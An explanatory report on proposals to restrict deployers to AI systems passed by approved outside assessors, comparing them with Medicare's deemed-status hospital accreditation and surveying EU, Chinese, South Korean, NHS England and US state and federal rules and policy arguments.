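# Requiring deployers to use only accredited AI systems: the proposals and the evidence from deemed-status regimes

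## What deemed status is and what an accredited-only rule would require

An organisation has deemed status when the law treats it as meeting public requirements because an approved private assessor has passed it. A long-standing US example is in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. A hospital that wants Medicare to pay for its patients must meet federal health and safety requirements. To show that it does, it can let a state agency inspect it or pay a private accreditor approved by the federal government. Once the accreditor passes the hospital, the government deems the requirements met and does not send its own inspectors for routine checks.

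An accredited-only rule would apply part of this arrangement to artificial intelligence. An organisation could buy or use an AI system only if an approved outside assessor had examined and passed it. The legal duty would fall on the deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system in its own work, such as a hospital, a bank or a city government. But the developer, the company that built the system, has most of what an assessor would need to see.

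### The parties and the vocabulary

Any regime of this kind has four main parties. An authority, normally a public body, approves assessors and can withdraw that approval. An assessor examines the assessed party and passes or fails it, and the user relies on the result.

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the assessor from the certifier, who issues the certificate, though one body can do both jobs. It also distinguishes the applicant, who seeks the certificate, from the object that the certificate describes. In its example, a corporation builds an AI system, a consulting firm assesses it, a government agency certifies it, and consumers use the result to decide what to buy. Sometimes the applicant issues its own certificate, which creates a conflict of interest. An accredited-only rule excludes self-certification by definition.

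The European Union's AI Act has the same roles under different names. Its assessors are called "notified bodies", and a public authority in each country approves them. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (2021), a guide to the draft Act, equates that authority with what most industries call an accreditation body.

Health care and product testing use "accreditation" for different things. Rooney and van Ostenberg's *Licensure, Accreditation, and Certification* (1999) gives the health-care meanings. Licensure is government permission to operate or practise, based on minimum standards. Accreditation is a judgment by a recognised body, usually non-governmental, that an organisation meets published standards, which are typically higher than the minimum. Certification can apply to a person or an organisation and usually signals extra competence, as when a specialty board certifies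 an obstetrician.

Product testers use the word "accreditation" differently. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines certification as an independent body's written assurance that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. It defines accreditation as formal recognition that a certification body itself works to international standards. ANSI's *Difference Between Accreditation and Certification* quotes the current standard's definition, which also concerns only the assessor's competence, impartiality and consistency. A product tester would therefore speak of a certified AI system and an accredited assessor. The phrase "accredited AI system" follows the health-care usage and means a system that an approved assessor has passed.

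### How Medicare deeming works

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare. Its June 2026 final rule, *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)*, describes and amends the deeming procedure. The amendments take effect on 16 June 2027 and keep the basic sequence, which predates the rule.

Deemed status is based on the Medicare conditions, which are health and safety requirements in federal regulation. For hospitals, these are called "conditions of participation" and cover areas such as nursing services, infection control, medical records and patients' rights. A hospital that does not comply risks losing its Medicare agreement and the right to bill the programme.

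A state inspection is one way to show compliance. In US health care, an on-site inspection is called a survey, and the person who carries it out is a surveyor. The state agency surveys the hospital on the federal government's behalf and sends CMS its findings and a recommendation. CMS then decides whether the hospital qualifies. The government pays for this survey, according to *Hospital Oversight in Medicare*, a National Health Policy Forum policy brief from the mid-2000s.

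Under the private route, an organisation that wants to accredit hospitals for Medicare purposes must first apply to CMS. eCFR's *Application and re-application procedures for national accrediting organizations*, the online text of the regulation now in force, requires the application to include a table comparing the accreditor's standards with the Medicare conditions, copies of its surveyors' forms and instructions, evidence that it employs enough surveyors, its policies on conflicts of interest, and its three most recent audited financial statements. The public gets 30 days to comment, and CMS must announce a decision within 210 days of a complete application. To be approved, the accreditor's programme must give "reasonable assurance" that the facilities it passes meet or exceed the Medicare conditions. CMS can grant approval for at most six years.

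Nine accreditors are currently approved for facilities that Medicare certifies, and together they survey more than 9,000 providers a year, according to a fact sheet from CMS (2026). So far they have written their own standards, which must match or exceed Medicare's. A 2026 rule requires them to adopt Medicare's regulatory wording as their minimum from June 2027, though they may still require more. The rule also restricts the consulting that accreditors sell to the facilities they inspect.

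The accreditor must then survey the facility without warning, and must return within 36 months. CMS says the visits are unannounced because a facility with notice might paint, clear the corridors or call staff back from leave. According to the National Health Policy Forum, survey teams from the Joint Commission, the largest hospital accreditor, met senior managers and care staff two decades ago, read medical records and toured the building. They also followed selected patients from one department to the next to see how care worked in practice.

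A hospital that passes receives deemed status, and the statute gives the government little discretion to refuse it. Under the text in the Social Security Administration's *Effect of Accreditation*, once the government has accepted that an accreditor's pass demonstrates compliance, it "shall treat" most accredited providers as meeting the conditions. The 2026 rule describes the accreditor as only recommending that CMS deem the provider compliant.

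Deemed status spares the hospital routine state surveys, but state surveyors still investigate complaints and check samples of the accreditors' work in validation surveys. These surveys have often found serious deficiencies that the accreditor had not cited. A hospital with significant deficiencies loses its deemed status and returns to state oversight until it complies.

Private accreditation is voluntary, and a hospital that drops it can go on billing Medicare, according to CMS's *Accreditation of Medicare Certified Providers & Suppliers*. Even so, 4,671 of 5,585 US hospitals were accredited in 2003 (National Health Policy Forum brief). Accreditation helped them market themselves and negotiate with health plans, and many states accepted it in place of their own licensing requirements. Administrators of unaccredited rural hospitals mostly cited cost as the reason they went without it.

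A few Medicare services are accredited-only. Outside hospitals, a supplier of advanced imaging such as MRI or CT must be accredited before Medicare will pay for the scans, with no option of a state survey instead. CMS's *Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* lists home infusion therapy and diabetes self-management training as the other services that only accreditors survey.

### The three levels of finding

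Surveyors grade their findings according to the structure of the regulations, which divide each Medicare condition into several narrower standards. The original hospital rules had 16 conditions and about 100 standards.

A **standard-level** deficiency means the facility falls short on one or more aspects of a condition, but not severely. A **condition-level** deficiency means the failure substantially limits the facility's capacity to give adequate care, or harms patients' health and safety. Failing a single standard can be enough, depending on the nature and severity of the failure. **Immediate jeopardy** is a condition-level deficiency that has caused, or is likely to cause, serious injury, harm, impairment or death.

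The grade of a deficiency determines what happens to the hospital. A hospital with only standard-level deficiencies still counts as compliant with the condition, while a condition-level finding can lead to expulsion from Medicare. An accreditor that finds immediate jeopardy must tell CMS within two business days. In the mid-2000s, the hospital then had 23 days to fix the problem or face termination, compared with as many as 90 days for less urgent faults. An AI regime would need some equivalent of these grades, because an assessor that could only pass or fail a system could not require a repair without taking the system out of use.

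### Where the arrangement came from

Private inspection of US hospitals is older than Medicare. The American College of Surgeons set its first minimum standard in 1918, and in 1951 it joined other medical and hospital associations to form what is now the Joint Commission. When Congress created Medicare in 1965, the Joint Commission already accredited about 60 percent of the nation's hospitals. Medicare needed as many hospitals as possible quickly, so Congress let Joint Commission accreditation replace a government review. An older version of the statute, in the Social Security Administration's *Compilation of the Social Security Laws*, names the Commission. The Commission's standards also became the first Medicare conditions, so the government initially had no separate standard.

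Critics objected almost at once that some standards were too low and surveys too rare. In 1972 Congress gave the government power to set higher standards, run validation surveys and withdraw deemed status. In 2008 Congress ended the Joint Commission's special standing, and the law now covers any approved national accreditor.

### What an assessor could accredit in AI

It is fairly clear what a hospital accreditor should inspect, but an AI accreditor could inspect at least four things: the model, the system built on it, the organisation that deploys the system, and the assessor.

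The model is the trained core, such as a large language model, and many products can share one. The system is the model plus everything around it, including its standing instructions, its content filters, the databases it searches and the tools it can operate. If a model passes an assessment, that does not mean a system built on it would pass. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a model which refuses harmful requests in an ordinary chat may still do harm inside software that lets it take many steps on its own. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk low even when the model has worrying abilities. They call judging the whole by a part an "abstraction error".

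Developers keep many variants of their models, including versions adapted for specific customers, and an audit may cover only the best-behaved product, which should worry buyers in particular. Partly for this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors of the most advanced developers to examine the whole company, including its security and internal decision-making. A deployer would learn a good deal about the supplier from such an audit, but not whether a particular product suits a particular hospital ward. Brundage and colleagues accept that high-risk settings need further assessment at the point of use.

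Accrediting the deploying organisation means checking how it chooses, tests and supervises the AI it uses, as the Joint Commission's AI certification does. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, can serve the same purpose, but a certificate under it covers the organisation's processes and does not show whether any given product works. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes combining a certificate for the management system with another for the product. Brundage and colleagues say that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's frontier model is fully credible only if that model or system has also been audited.

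The other forms of accreditation depend on first accrediting the assessor. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) describes how, under the EU's AI Act, an organisation applying to become a notified body must state which assessment activities and AI technologies it claims competence in. Once notified, it can issue certificates that last up to five years, and it can restrict or revoke them if the system stops complying. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors and an oversight body with the power to revoke accreditation. The oversight body would be modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of US public companies.

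### Where the comparison with Medicare stops

Medicare accredits the organisation that delivers care. An accredited-only AI rule concerns a product that the organisation buys. Even the imaging requirement attaches to the supplier of the scans, and the maker of the scanner is not the accredited party. The difference moves the parties around:

| Role | Medicare deeming for hospitals | Accredited-only AI rule |
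|---|---|---|
| Approving authority | CMS | A public body that the rule names |
| Assessor | An approved accreditor | An approved private assessor |
| Assessed party | The hospital | Usually the developer |
| Party with the legal duty | The hospital | The deployer |
| Route without a private assessor | State survey | None, unless the rule adds one |

A hospital that fails a survey can fix the problem itself, for example by retraining nurses or repairing sprinklers, but a deployer whose AI system loses accreditation can usually do little except wait for the developer to fix it or switch to another product. The loss would also affect every other deployer of that system at once, whereas a hospital's loss of deemed status leaves other hospitals unaffected. Medicare surveyors inspect care where it is delivered, while someone assessing an AI product may never see the clinic or office that uses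 it.

The Medicare record is therefore good evidence on how well private assessors inspect and how well a government can supervise them, but much weaker evidence on restricting what organisations may buy. Assessors also cannot make up for a lack of standards. Accreditors inspect hospitals against public conditions that have been revised over decades, and Brundage and colleagues stress that AI auditing likewise depends on having meaningful standards to audit against.

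### How much force a pass can have

The same examination can have very different legal consequences. At the strong end, the law bans the use of a product that has not passed. The EU's CE mark, which Cihon and colleagues cite as a compulsory scheme, comes close, since products that need the mark cannot lawfully be sold without it. But it mainly restricts sellers, and the law lets the makers of many products, including many high-risk AI systems, do the assessment themselves. A full accredited-only rule would bind deployers and require an outside assessor.

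A somewhat weaker rule would make accreditation a condition of public funding. An organisation could still use unaccredited systems, but the government would not pay for them. Medicare works this way, since a hospital outside the programme can stay open under its state licence. But for a hospital that depends on Medicare income, the condition is close to an outright ban. Governments can also attach the condition to their own purchases. Brundage and colleagues recommend audit requirements in public procurement, with the strictest requirements for fields such as health and defence.

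The law can give an advantage to those who choose an examined system and still leave everyone free to use an unexamined one. Deemed status is one such advantage, because it exempts a hospital from the routine state survey. For AI, one possible advantage is a better position in court. The law has not settled what reasonable care means for a company that deploys frontier AI, and Brundage and colleagues argue that a credible audit would help the company show, before anything went wrong, that it had followed recognised practice. Cihon and colleagues also mention tax credits as an inducement.

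A voluntary label, such as the US Energy Star label for appliances, has no legal effect and works only if customers care about it. Voluntary labels can become mandatory, though. ISO notes that certification is already a legal or contractual requirement in some industries, and a large enough buyer can require it of its suppliers without any new law.

Compulsion seems to raise compliance. Cihon and colleagues report higher compliance under mandatory programmes, although some studies find voluntary ones more cost-effective. Only the ban and, where public money is at stake, the payment condition would require deployers to use accredited systems. The legal advantage and the label would leave the choice of system to the deployer.

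## Rules and proposals that limit buyers to approved AI

In late 2026, most organisations could lawfully use an AI system that no outside assessor had approved. The closest rules to an accredited-only requirement cover particular buyers or uses. New York City bars employers from using automated hiring tools without a recent independent bias audit, and US federal agencies buy cloud services through FedRAMP, a security authorisation programme. Broader AI laws mostly place duties on developers or establish assessors whose use is voluntary.

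### The European Union's ban on unregistered systems

The EU's AI Act bans the use of high-risk AI systems that are missing from the EU database, but only by public bodies. Under *Article 26* (European Commission), a public authority that finds a system is not in the database "shall not use that system" and must inform the distributor or the provider (the company that puts the system on the market, usually the developer). High-risk uses include sorting job applicants, marking exams and deciding who receives welfare benefits. Article 49 (SpringLex, 2024) also requires the authority to register itself and its use of the system before that use begins, except for systems used in critical infrastructure.

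Article 26 imposes no such ban on private deployers. A bank does not have to look up a system before using it, but it must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

Registration is also a much weaker test than accreditation. The provider makes the entry, and for most high-risk systems no outsider has examined the system by then. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of high-risk use. In seven of them (critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the courts), the European Commission's *Article 43* requires the provider to check its own system under a procedure called internal control, without a notified body.

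The eighth area is biometrics, which covers remote identification, categorisation of people and emotion recognition. If the provider has fully applied the relevant official standards, it may choose between internal control and a notified body. Otherwise it must use a notified body, which examines the technical documentation and the provider's quality management. When the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority or an EU institution, a public market surveillance authority replaces the notified body.

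AI in products that already have their own EU safety law, such as lifts, toys and medical devices, follows the assessment procedure in that law, with the AI Act's requirements added. Many medical devices must therefore be assessed by a notified body. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amended Act does not require an outside assessment merely because a product contains a high-risk AI component. Notified bodies that assess these products must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

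The "harmonised standards" that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request matter because the law presumes that a system which conforms to them meets the matching requirements of the Act. This "presumption of conformity" resembles deemed status in legal form, but it comes from following a standard, and a provider can claim it without any assessor. The amended Act also has a true deeming clause, under which a high-risk system that satisfies certain conditions in the EU's separate law on the cybersecurity of digital products "shall be deemed to comply" with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

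The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one harmonised standard by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated that month. That standard concerns the provider's quality management, and the rest were still in development. The delay could increase outside assessment of biometric systems, since a provider with no standard to apply has to go to a notified body. In the other seven areas, providers will still check themselves, but with less official guidance on what to check.

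The delay also moved the start of the high-risk rules, including the ban on unregistered systems, to 2 December 2027 for the eight listed areas and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

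The amendments also make the Commission's AI Office responsible for some of the outside assessments that Article 43 requires. These are assessments of high-risk systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose model, or that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission must delegate the work to a notified body and can withdraw the delegation with immediate effect. The provider pays the notified body directly.

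The EU could extend outside assessment without passing a new law. Article 43 lets the Commission require assessment by notified bodies in the seven self-assessed areas, after considering how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity. This would bring the Act much closer to an accredited-only regime, although providers would still have the duty to obtain the assessment.

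### China's filing and registration rules

China's rules, mainly a set of interim measures from 2023, are already in force and apply to any organisation that offers generative AI to the public, including a business that builds its service on another company's model. Providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the cyberspace authorities. According to the Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau's guide to filing and registration, a provincial cyberspace office forwards the application to the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which publishes the filing number of each service that passes.

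Operators of apps that call a model someone else has already filed, for instance through a programming interface, follow a separate procedure and register with the local cyberspace office. Under the guide, only services that call a filed model directly can use this procedure. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to Chinese customers would face the full filing procedure if it used an unfiled model, so it has a strong reason to choose one from the published list.

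In its notice on filings for September and October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China reported 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps or functions as of 31 October. In those two months, it added 133 filings and local offices added 224 registrations. An app already online must display the name of the model it uses and the filing or registration number, prominently or on its product page, which lets a customer check whether the model is on the list.

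Article 2 of the measures excludes companies, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A factory that uses an unfiled model to write maintenance reports, for example, is outside the rules. The boundary is less clear when one business sells to another. The law firm Han Kun (2023) advised that a product sold to a company would probably count as a public service if the company used it to serve the public, as with a customer-service bot. The firm also thought that a company could fall under the rules by repackaging someone else's product, or by offering a trial version that had enough users.

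Some local subsidies extend the filing requirement to uses that the national measures leave out. Under the Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area's guide to "model vouchers" for the first half of 2026, organisations in the zone can claim up to half the cost of a contract for AI model services, to a maximum of 5 million yuan, if the service has a filing with the national regulator. Eligible fields include manufacturing, finance, medicine and education, and the money can pay for a model installed on the buyer's own machines. The filing requirement is a condition of payment, like Medicare's, but a manufacturer can much more easily do without the money.

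In both of China's procedures, a government office decides whether a system passes. Neither procedure uses approved private accreditors, so China's record provides no evidence of how such accreditors behave. The arrangement is closer to licensing. The test also has a different purpose from most schemes in this field, because the duty to file depends on a service's potential to influence public opinion.

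### Public purchasing in South Korea and the English health service

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, contains a milder rule for public buyers. Under Article 30, a government body that intends to use "high-impact" AI must give priority consideration to products and services that have been verified or certified. High-impact AI means systems that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in fields such as health care, hiring and lending. Under the same article, companies that supply such AI should try to have it verified beforehand.

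Neither duty bans unverified products. An agency that considers a verified product first may still buy an unverified one, and the article places no purchasing duty on private hospitals or lenders. The preference could matter commercially, however, because a supplier that expects to sell to the state has a reason to seek verification before it bids.

NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, has set purchasing requirements for ambient scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical notes. Its guidance of April 2025 sets out the national standards on clinical safety, data protection and cybersecurity that these products must meet. Scribes that use generative AI to summarise a consultation must also be registered as medical devices, in at least the lowest class. In June 2025 NHS England wrote to health organisations to warn them against products that did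 not meet these requirements.

The guidance restricts the deployer's purchases, as an accredited-only rule would, but the checks behind it are weaker. Manufacturers of the lowest class of medical device declare their own conformity, and the supplier register that NHS England opened in January 2026 relies on self-certification. The deploying organisation must also carry out its own clinical safety assessment under a national standard. A hospital trust that follows the guidance therefore has considerably fewer AI scribes to choose from, but it may still buy one that no approved outside body has examined.

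### US laws and bills that bind developers

Illinois SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires outside assessment of some AI developers, but not of deployers. From 2028, large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI, must undergo an independent audit concerning catastrophic risks every year. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares the law with other state and federal measures. Auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developer, but the law does not name an authority to approve them, and a deeming regime depends on one.

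Two federal proposals would supply that authority. The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require very large frontier developers to undergo an assessment every six months. Independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies licensed through the Department of Commerce, would check whether the developer was containing catastrophic risks. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would develop evaluation frameworks and standards for these assessments.

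The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft released in June 2026, also provides for licensed IVOs to audit frontier models every six months, with CAISI as the main licensing body. The draft would shield IVOs from most lawsuits and override some state laws on AI governance. Its effect on existing state schemes would depend on the scope of that override.

None of these three measures would impose a new duty on a hospital or bank. Either could keep using a model whose developer had failed an audit unless the government restricted the model itself. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a draft bill that Anthropic proposed to Congress would allow such a restriction only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control of a model, on a scale of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

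Kalkar and colleagues object that laws of this kind fail to distinguish the company under evaluation from the people who need the results. They point to a survey in which 91 percent of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function. Those organisations need evidence about how a product performs in their own work. Kalkar and colleagues would tie each finding to a defined service, version and setting, and would not automatically apply it to another. They also think many uses need no IVO. In their example, one model might both screen job applicants and draft emails, and only the screening might warrant an outside evaluation.

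The objection fairly describes the Illinois law and the federal proposals. It applies less well to the other states, where legislators have either not specified what IVOs will examine or told them to examine AI systems.

### US laws that create assessors

California's SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, creates a process for designating IVOs. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending or ending it. This deadline applies to the agency, although Kalkar and colleagues describe 2028 as the date by which would-be IVOs must be designated.

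An applicant will have to show its qualifications and set out the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider, at a minimum, whether the applicant can assess the risks of AI in operation, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is free of control by the party it assesses. That party may still pay for the work. The agency's procedures for ending a designation must take account of failures such as false statements in an application or audit report, inadequate records and cybersecurity lapses. Working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will advise on the standards and criteria.

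SB 813 lacks much of what makes Medicare deeming work. It contains no equivalent of the Medicare conditions for an AI system to meet, so two designated IVOs could legally examine the same product by different tests. It also has no counterpart to Medicare's validation surveys. Each year an IVO must report its standards and methods to the agency and the legislature, along with relevant changes in its governance or funding, but it does not have to report how many systems it examined or how many failed.

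Under section 8898.4, the law does not require anyone to engage an IVO, or to undergo an audit as a condition of developing, deploying or operating AI in California. The section also provides that the law is not a state endorsement of any system. An audit may be relevant evidence in a later lawsuit, but it does not settle the case.

An early version of the bill, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), was closer to accreditation. It would have had the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications and to withdraw the certificate from any that no longer met the requirements. The signed law has designated assessors but no certificate, so a California hospital that wanted to buy only accredited systems would have no official list of them.

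A companion law, AB 1405, regulates a wider group of auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, an unregistered person may not offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit". SB 813 defines this as an audit of the controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors must avoid financial or business ties that would impair their independence, and may not seek a job with the audited company during the audit. Earlier versions of the bill would have kept auditor and client apart for 12 months before and after the audit. The public can report misconduct through the registry, and the agency can remove an auditor and refer the case to the Attorney General.

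The two laws change little at first for companies that use AI. These companies can already commission independent tests, as CIO Dive notes. By 2029 they should also be able to check whether an auditor has registered and whether the state has designated it as an IVO.

Connecticut's pilot is more directly useful to a buyer because it concerns AI systems. HB 5222, passed in May 2026, allows the state to select up to five IVOs to assess systems against the state's own risk standards. Kalkar and colleagues list the Department of Consumer Protection as the designating authority. The scheme therefore has most of what an accredited-only rule needs, including an approving authority, approved assessors, a public standard and an assessed product. Participation is voluntary, and the incentive is some help in civil cases.

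Two other states are at an earlier stage. Ohio's HB 628, introduced in December 2025, would let the Attorney General license IVOs on a voluntary basis and revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or relied on obsolete methods. Virginia's HB 797, enacted in April 2026, commissions a study of whether IVOs would be useful to the state.

### Accreditation of health-care organisations that use AI

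Two US health-care accreditors now offer programmes for AI. In June 2026, the Joint Commission introduced a voluntary certification for hospitals that use AI. It examines how the hospital governs its AI and does not test any AI product. The Commission had prepared for the certification by issuing guidance in September 2025, written with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. The guidance covers topics such as oversight structures, protection of patient data, monitoring of tools in use, reporting of safety incidents and staff training.

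URAC, a non-profit that accredits pharmacies and health plans, among others, launched an AI accreditation programme in September 2025. The programme has one track for organisations that develop health-care AI and another for those that use it, so a hospital and its supplier could both be accredited.

Neither programme restricts what a hospital may buy. A hospital with Joint Commission certification may use any lawful AI product, accredited or not, as long as it chooses and supervises the product as the certification requires. Medicare does not make AI accreditation a condition of payment.

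### The rules side by side

The table runs roughly from the rules that most restrict a deployer's choice of AI to those that leave it untouched.

| Rule and status | Who is bound | What is assessed | Who assesses | Effect on the deployer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26(8); from December 2027 | Public authorities | Whether the system is in the EU database | The authority checks; the provider makes the entry | May not use an unregistered high-risk system |
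| China, filing of generative AI services; in force | Providers of public services that could influence opinion | The service and its security assessment | Cyberspace authorities | A deployer serving the public must file, or build on a filed model |
| China, registration of apps; in force | Operators of public apps that call a filed model | The app and the model it uses | Local cyberspace offices | Favours models on the published list |
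| NHS England, ambient scribes; guidance since 2025 | NHS organisations and their suppliers | Safety, data protection and security of the product | Largely the supplier, plus the deployer's own safety check | Should use only products that meet the standards |
| EU AI Act, biometric systems; from December 2027 | Providers | The system's documentation and the provider's quality management | A notified body, or the provider if it has applied the standards | Indirect, through what may be sold |
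| EU AI Act, AI in regulated products; from August 2028 | Manufacturers | The product, including its AI | As the product's own safety law provides | Indirect, through what may be sold |
| EU AI Act, seven other high-risk areas; from December 2027 | Providers | The system | The provider | Indirect, through what may be sold |
| Beijing development zone, model vouchers; first half of 2026 | Organisations that want the subsidy | Whether the model service has a national filing | Cyberspace authorities | No subsidy for unfiled models |
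| South Korea, AI Basic Act, Article 30; in force | Government bodies | High-impact AI products and services | Verification and certification bodies | Must consider verified products first |
| Illinois SB 315; audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers | Catastrophic risks | Independent auditors | None |
| FRONTIER AI Act; introduced July 2026 | Very large frontier developers | Catastrophic risks | IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce | None |
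| Great American AI Act; draft, June 2026 | Frontier developers | Catastrophic risks | IVOs licensed mainly by CAISI | None |
| California AB 1405; registry by January 2029 | AI auditors | The auditor's registration and conduct | Government Operations Agency | None |
| California SB 813; criteria by January 2028 | The agency, and bodies that seek designation | The IVO's competence and independence | Government Operations Agency | None |
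| Connecticut HB 5222; pilot enacted May 2026 | Nobody; voluntary | AI systems, against state standards | Up to five approved IVOs | None |
| Ohio HB 628; introduced December 2025 | Bodies that seek a licence | The IVO's independence and methods | Attorney General | None |
| Virginia HB 797; enacted April 2026 | A state commission | Whether IVOs would be useful | The commission | None |
| Joint Commission certification; since June 2026 | Nobody; voluntary | The hospital's governance of AI | Joint Commission | None |
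| URAC accreditation; since September 2025 | Nobody; voluntary | Organisations that develop or use health-care AI | URAC | None |

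## Four views on whether deployers should be held to accredited AI

Few people have argued for or against an accredited-only rule specifically. Most proposals for outside assessment concern developers, and duties on deployers are usually one part of a larger scheme. Still, the proposals imply four positions on deployers. Some writers would make assessment compulsory, while others would reward it and leave companies free to refuse. A third group would have public bodies assess the most dangerous systems, or closely supervise the private firms that do. Some US officials, investors and health-policy advocates oppose requiring any approval before a developer can supply its customers.

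### Making assessment compulsory

The argument for requiring deployers to use accredited AI starts with how little buyers know about the systems. Kalkar and colleagues observe that a hospital or bank needs data, logs and access to the underlying model to test an AI system properly, but can rarely get these from the developer. Brundage and colleagues point out that publishing more information would only partly help, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Small buyers are in the weakest position, since many rural clinics and community health systems lack the expertise to validate a model, according to *Building Trust in Health AI*, a statement by the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI).

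A buyer who cannot tell a well-tested product from a poorly tested one has little reason to pay extra for testing, so a careful developer may never recover the cost. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) call buyers' uncertainty about AI risk a market failure and a major barrier to adoption by large companies.

Assessors also need customers before they can invest. The Certification Working Group, made up of academics, auditors and technology companies, explains in *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) that standards writers, certifiers and applicants must all spend money before a scheme can operate, and that none of them will do so without a clear sign of demand. The group would like governments to create that demand, with help from private organisations that have large purchasing budgets.

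Shawn Griffin, head of the accreditor URAC, described the same difficulty to Fierce Healthcare, saying that organisations seldom seek accreditation unless regulators require it, and that regulators hesitate to require it until many organisations have it. About ten organisations had signed contracts for URAC's AI accreditation a few months after its launch, and Griffin called the interest unprecedented. A legal duty on deployers would give developers a reason to seek accreditation before it became common, because they could no longer sell deployers unaccredited systems.

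Supporters of compulsion also doubt that a voluntary scheme would last. The think tank Third Way objected in a 2026 memo that AI developers can leave one at any time. Kalkar and colleagues cite a Quinnipiac University poll in which 86 percent of Americans favoured mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if they slowed development. The poll question was about developers, so support for restricting what a hospital or small business may buy could be lower.

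### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a detailed scheme of compulsory private oversight. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at the AI company Anthropic. They first released the proposal in December 2019. They argue that governments lack the technical ability to write detailed rules for AI, and that industry standards bodies lack the democratic authority to settle questions such as what counts as discrimination. They would therefore have governments set the goals and private firms compete to find ways of meeting them.

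A government would first set an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and then license several private regulators that could show their methods achieved it. Every organisation in the scheme would have to contract with one of these regulators, pay it and follow its requirements. The regulator could monitor its clients and, with the government's authorisation, fine them. The government would audit the results and could suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that fell short.

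Organisations could switch regulators, and Hadfield and Clark expect them to choose based on cost and efficiency. In theory no regulator could attract clients by being lenient, because each would have to meet the same public goals to keep its licence.

The scheme would cover organisations that deploy AI as well as those that build it. A bank, for example, might have to let its private regulator sample its transactions automatically and check how its AI systems perform. The scheme would require the bank to have a regulator but not to choose its systems from an approved list, although a regulator could presumably impose one on its clients.

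Hadfield and Clark's example for frontier models places the duty on developers alone, so a hospital that bought access to a model would have no duty of its own. The government would set a date by which each developer had to hire a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses. A panel of experts would license these companies if their work justified "high confidence" that the model would not help non-state groups produce biological weapons.

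Hadfield and Clark acknowledge weaknesses in the proposal. A private regulator might help its clients cheat to win their business, and a field with only two or three developers might be too small to support competing regulators. Governments might also fail to fund their own oversight, which Hadfield and Clark say happened in US aviation before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. But a government would have far fewer bodies to watch, perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

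### A registry that binds users

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposes restricting users directly. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which published the proposal, and Tim O'Reilly runs a technology publishing company.

Under their plan, developers of large models would have to confidentially report each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a government registry. Developers would keep the model itself. A false or inadequate disclosure could lead to removal from the registry, among other penalties. It would be unlawful to deploy an unregistered model or use its services, and this ban would apply to companies, individuals and government bodies that buy such services.

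The ban on use would help enforce the duty to register, since customers would have a reason to ask a developer for proof of registration before signing a contract. It might also reach developers abroad, because a government can penalise the domestic organisations that buy from a foreign company even if it struggles to penalise the company itself.

However, a developer would not have to pass any test to register a model. Hadfield and colleagues wanted governments to find out who was building powerful models before deciding what to require of them. They described registration as a foundation for stricter licensing where lawmakers saw a need, such as for models that help manage the power grid. *AI Model Registries* (2024), written with Cuéllar and O'Reilly, also presents national registries of frontier models as a foundation for AI governance.

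The threshold would also need updating. In 2023 Hadfield and colleagues suggested setting it near or slightly above the capabilities of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. That level would now cover many ordinary products.

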